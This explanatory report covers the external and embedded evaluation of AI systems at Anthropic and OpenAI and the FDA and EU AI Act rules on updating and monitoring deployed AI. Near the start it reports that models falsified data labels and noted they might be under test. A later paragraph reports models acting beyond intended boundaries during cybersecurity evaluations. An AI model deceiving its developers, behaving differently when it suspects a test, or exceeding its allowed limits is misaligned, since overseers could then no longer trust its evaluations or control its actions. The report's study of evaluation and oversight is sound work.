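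Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. The model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples it wrote that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the findings METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories defined in advance, and it decides what falls into them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*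 (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions.

The first results came three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could disclose these redactions only because it had negotiated the right to do so.

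OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table draws on OpenAI's announcement and the assessors' own statements. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the announcement at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
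| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; unpaid |

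OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that the assessors may publish, but that the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo may not report what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and it says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report.

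OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors employee-like access in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said conversations with staff matter because "they tell you what you're missing." OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

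### Who should run the tests

A firm knows its system, holds the data and can test every change the same day. The outsiders in Singapore depended on the hospital's busy doctors to define a good summary, and further rounds of testing would have taken more of the doctors' time. Outsiders can also create risks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that the test set-up and controls at two external testing partners had allowed models to act beyond the intended boundaries during cybersecurity evaluations.

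Outside testers are useful because they have less to gain from a good score. Michigan's researchers, for example, found Epic's first sepsis model less accurate than Epic's own figures suggested. METR read both the public and the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic estimated that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below double but called a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Nobody outside the company could have judged this from the public version.

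Working for another organization does not make a tester independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, and some METR employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, as METR itself discloses. An accountant with such ties might have to refuse an audit. Mowshowitz doubts that Goodfire's work differs much from a contractor's, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. The problem is milder for commercial testers in a scheme like Singapore's, but a client who dislikes the result can still hire someone else next time.

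These objections are about incentives and don't show that any particular finding was wrong. In its November reports, METR contradicted its host on an important point, which is some evidence that it can resist pressure. The objection about access is harder to answer, because a company that can end an arrangement at will can do so just when the results become uncomfortable. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

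Testers may also need to keep their questions secret from the firm. If a developer sees the questions, it can train the next version on them, and the repeated test will overstate the improvement. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an outside evaluation has to keep both the test and the model private, and explores cryptography and special hardware as ways to do this. An ordinary firm can get part of the benefit by letting the tester hold back some questions for the next round.

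Participants in the Singapore pilot wanted standards that would lead two testers to the same result on the same system. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, raised a similar concern about AI companies in October, saying that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. The two firms that tested Changi Airport's chatbot used different methods, and OpenAI gave its four assessors largely different questions, so one tester's findings can rarely be checked against another's. Giving two testers the same question would cost more, but it would show how much a result depends on the tester.

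## Rules that tie repeated evaluation to changes in design

Nobody required the firms in Singapore to test again, and the US guidance for banks is not enforceable. A vehicle recall is binding, but it comes only after a fault appears. Two bodies of law deal more directly with AI systems that change or perform worse while in use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical software get approval for changes before making them. The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems ("providers") to monitor those systems throughout their life.

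### Approval for changes in advance

A US maker of medical devices must normally get new authorization before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If the maker keeps retraining its software, this could mean an application for every version. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The maker can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how to write one. The FDA finalized the guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

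The plan starts with a description of modifications, which lists each intended change and how the device should perform afterwards. Changes can include retraining on new data, supporting another brand of scanner or adding an input such as the patient's age. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific, testable changes, and they must stay within the device's intended use. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether updates will be automatic and whether every hospital will get the same version.

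The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The maker chooses the metrics, statistical tests and acceptance criteria in advance, and keeps the test data separate from the training data. If a new version does not meet the criteria, the maker must record the failure and may not release the change. The maker may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

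The protocol should require the maker to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original device. Suppose a plan allows sensitivity to fall by up to 10 percentage points. If the maker compared each version only with the previous one, three updates that each lost 9 points could lower sensitivity from 90% to 63%. A comparison with the original would rule out any version with sensitivity below 80%.

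The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and how the tests control those risks. It also covers how the changes affect each other, because two changes that are harmless separately may cause a fault together.

The guidance includes hypothetical examples of what a plan does not cover. In one, a maker retrains software that detects when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan allows an update that reduces false alarms while keeping sensitivity close to the original. But the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker has to apply again before it can advertise this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

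In another example, the maker of ventilator software makes a planned change but has to test it against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. It too has to apply again. A maker that could choose its reference standard after seeing the results could make a poor update look good. In the sepsis studies, changing the definition alone moved the same model's AUROC between 0.85 and 0.94.

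### A lung scan program and its second version

Fibresolve, from the US company Imvaria, analyses lung CT scans to help specialists diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs, before they use invasive tests such as a biopsy. The FDA authorized the original version in January 2024, after 562 days according to the consultancy Innolitics. Imvaria later applied to add a change control plan. The FDA's public record shows that the agency received this application on 30 June 2025 and cleared it on 7 November, about four months later.

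According to the summary the FDA (2025) published with its clearance, the plan allows Imvaria to change the model's architecture, add training data and use extra inputs such as age, sex and lung function tests alongside the scan. The summary lists better performance as the expected benefit of a new architecture and worse clinical performance as a risk. To control this risk, Imvaria must compare the new version with the previous one by the same statistical standards as in the original authorization. The new version must be at least "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than a margin set in advance.

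In July 2026, Imvaria's researchers and others reported the numerical limits and the results for version 2 in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026). Version 2's sensitivity had to be above 30% and its specificity above 80%, and neither could be more than 10 points lower than version 1's. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, which is how much air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. If any of these is missing, the program uses version 1.

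| | Version 1 | Version 2 | 95% interval for version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 patients: sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | 34.4% to 55.3% |
| All 300 patients: specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | 83.0% to 91.7% |
| 137 patients with thin-slice scans: sensitivity | 55.0% | 57.5% | 42.2% to 71.5% |
| 137 patients with thin-slice scans: specificity | 82.5% | 84.5% | 76.0% to 90.4% |

The limit for sensitivity is low because the disease is hard to recognize on a scan. In the original study, a panel of experts identified only 20% of the cases on thin-slice scans, according to Innolitics.

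Version 2 met the limits on the full set of patients. Its specificity is less certain to exceed 80% on thin-slice scans, the kind Imvaria intends the program for, because the interval extends down to 76%. The non-inferiority test is also fairly lenient, because with this many patients, a version whose sensitivity was really 5 points worse would have had roughly an even chance of passing. A loss of 10 points is very unlikely, though, since the measured difference in sensitivity was +3.6 points, with an interval from −1.2 to +9.1.

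The results also do not prove that version 2 is better. The two versions disagreed on only 10 of the 300 patients. The published totals imply that version 2 corrected eight of version 1's errors and made two new ones. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. The paper reports a McNemar test with a p-value of 1.00, but this test seems to compare how many patients each version flagged (63 for both) rather than how often each was right.

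Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues tested version 2 on the same 300 patients that Imvaria had used to validate version 1. This makes the comparison more precise, but they acknowledge that it is not a new external validation. The patients came from two US centres and were enrolled in the source registries and trials between 2005 and 2018, so the test provides little evidence about current scanners or other hospitals. If Imvaria uses these patients for every update, it may gradually adapt the program to them.

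Among patients with well-preserved lung function, both versions detected only 11.8% of cases. The protocol compares the new version's performance in each subgroup with the previous version's, so a weakness that both versions share does not block an update.

### What the FDA knows after release

A change control plan lets a maker update its device but does not require it to, and the FDA does not consider it a deviation if the maker never carries out a planned change. In its guidance, the agency expects makers to monitor safety and performance as they release updates, and suggests that they consider criteria for returning to an earlier version. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024 (16.7%) had a change control plan.

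Makers must report serious harm and certain malfunctions to the FDA, but these reports are a poor way to detect drift. *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI after release, points out that a gradual decline in performance is not a reportable event. If a scan-reading program's sensitivity falls from 55% to 45%, each additional missed case looks like the misses that doctors already expect.

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked how makers, hospitals and others measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It said many evaluations rely on retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The agency asked which metrics and data sources people use, what prompts them to evaluate a device more closely, and how they define and respond to a decline in performance. It was particularly interested in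 methods already used at scale in clinical care.

The comment period ended on 1 December 2025. The request proposed no policy, and the FDA does not appear to have issued guidance based on the answers by early December 2026. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, in which it again asked for views on monitoring after release, among other topics. The paper received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). US and UK officials were still discussing suitable frameworks at a conference that October, RAPS also reported.

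No one appears to have counted the authorized devices with published performance data from after their release. The closest recent evidence is Lunde's (2026) review, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, which searched a trial register and the medical literature for every AI device the FDA had authorized by 5 December 2025.

| | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
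| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Effect on outcomes such as death or readmission evaluated | 3 | 0.2% |

These figures cover published trials rather than monitoring. Some trials may have taken place before release, and makers may hold unpublished monitoring data. Still, a hospital that wants to know how a device performs elsewhere will usually find little public evidence from prospective trials.

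### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's high-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants, as well as AI in some regulated products, such as many medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Some of these assessments are done by the providers themselves and others by outside bodies.

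Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later learning. The article sets no numerical limits, so whether a credit model with an AUROC of 0.70 is acceptable depends on its purpose and what is technically possible.

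**Article 13** requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also give its performance for particular groups and information that helps explain its output. They must list any changes the provider planned at the initial assessment. However, the article does not require a fidelity test, so a provider could supply an explanation tool without showing that its explanations match how the system produced the output.

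**Article 72** requires providers to monitor their systems after release. They must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, using information from deployers or other sources. The monitoring plan, which is part of the system's technical documentation, has to cover:

- how the provider collects, records and analyses this data
- how it uses the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and transparency
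- where relevant, how it analyses the system's interaction with other AI systems

The article does not specify how many cases a provider has to check, how often, or how large a decline should trigger a response. The 2024 text required the European Commission to adopt a template for the plan, with a list of mandatory elements, by 2 February 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the binding template with guidance.

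**Article 73** requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident, and generally within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate and correct the problem. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

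For medical devices already subject to equivalent reporting rules, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because the other incidents fall under medical device law.

A fall in performance may require action even if it causes no serious incident. Under Article 20 of the Act, a provider that has reason to think its system no longer complies must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. A decline therefore requires a response only if it makes the system non-compliant, which depends on what level of accuracy was appropriate for that system.

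The Act also provides a form of advance approval. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", but exempts changes that the provider defined at the initial assessment and included in its technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed this definition must be, and that EU medical device law has no direct equivalent. It describes the FDA's plans as the most developed model for filling this gap.

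### The new timetable

An amendment in 2026 postponed many of these duties. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which lawyers call the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, as the law firm Cooley reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out the new version of Article 113, which contains the dates:

| High-risk systems | Main requirements apply from |
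|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, such as those for employment, education or access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the product safety laws listed in Annex I, section A | 2 August 2028 |

AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, gives the same date for Annex III systems. The original date for these was 2 August 2026.

The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13 and 15. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX and that the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 has not changed. Formally, the duties to monitor systems and report incidents therefore appear to apply already, but only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. In practice, most providers probably have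 until the dates in the table to comply.

The technical standards are also late. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to turn the Act's general requirements into methods firms can follow, but they missed their original 2025 deadline. The Commission cited the lack of standards when it proposed the postponement. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025. A provider that follows a harmonized standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but only after the EU has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal.

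Standards could specify how to measure accuracy or robustness, for instance by requiring intervals and results for each group. They are less likely to set a single acceptable error rate, since a rate that is tolerable for sorting job applications would be far too high for a medical alarm. The Commission has also issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

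### How the two designs handle a decline

| | FDA change control plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets metrics and limits | The maker proposes them and the FDA reviews them before authorization | Largely the provider, subject to conformity assessment and supervision |
| Planned change | No new application if the maker follows the plan | No new conformity assessment if the documentation defined the change |
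| Unplanned change | New application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | New assessment if it is a substantial modification |
| Decline without any change to the system | The plan allows a planned fix but does not compel one | The provider must monitor, and must act if the system no longer complies |

Suppose a hospital buys new scanners and a lung program's sensitivity falls from 55% to 45%. If the program's FDA plan covers new training data, the maker can collect scans from the new machines, retrain the program and release the new version as soon as it passes the tests in the protocol. But the maker has to notice the problem first, and if its fixed test set contains only scans from older machines, a new version could pass without fixing the problem.

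A plan helps less if the cause is something nobody foresaw. For example, if doctors begin to use the program on patients outside its intended use, retraining it for those patients requires a new application. The FDA could approve broader plans, but it would have to judge changes whose risks neither the agency nor the maker can yet describe.

The EU's duty to monitor applies to the system's performance, so it covers even unforeseen causes of a decline. But a provider can collect and analyse data every year without learning much. If it declares a sensitivity of 80% and checks 50 confirmed cases a year, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, so a real fall to 72% would usually go undetected. An authority could argue that the monitoring plan was inadequate, but the Act sets no numerical standard it could cite.

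A provider could therefore combine the two approaches so that each fills gaps in the other. It could write acceptance limits like those in an FDA protocol into its EU monitoring plan, and apply them to fresh cases at fixed intervals as well as to new versions. In 2026, an international forum of medical device regulators published guidance on change control plans for software, intended to bring national rules closer together, according to the insurer Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026).

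### Makers, regulators and critics

Makers mainly value the speed. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that under the earlier rules, such improvements could take years to reach an authorized product. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the US surgeons' society SAGES, warns that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay improvements that would benefit patients. The argument for speed is good for corrections to known faults but weaker for an update like Fibresolve's, because patients would have lost little if the company had spent another few months testing it at a new hospital.

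The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging generative AI devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. It warns that a framework that is "poorly calibrated, in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools or discourage investment. The FDA presents its discussion paper as a way to protect patients and encourage innovation.

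Critics think the evidence lags behind the approvals. Lunde argues that clearance alone should no longer count as proof that a device is ready, and that makers should demonstrate a lasting benefit to patients. Neither system requires such proof for every update. A new version might be obsolete before a randomized trial of it ended, but a maker could run a trial of the original device and repeat it after major changes.

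Publishing more information would cost much less. The FDA already recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the test methods and the performance a new version must reach, excluding trade secrets. If makers also published their numerical limits and each update's test results, hospitals could judge whether a 10-point margin is acceptable for their patients and compare the results with their own.
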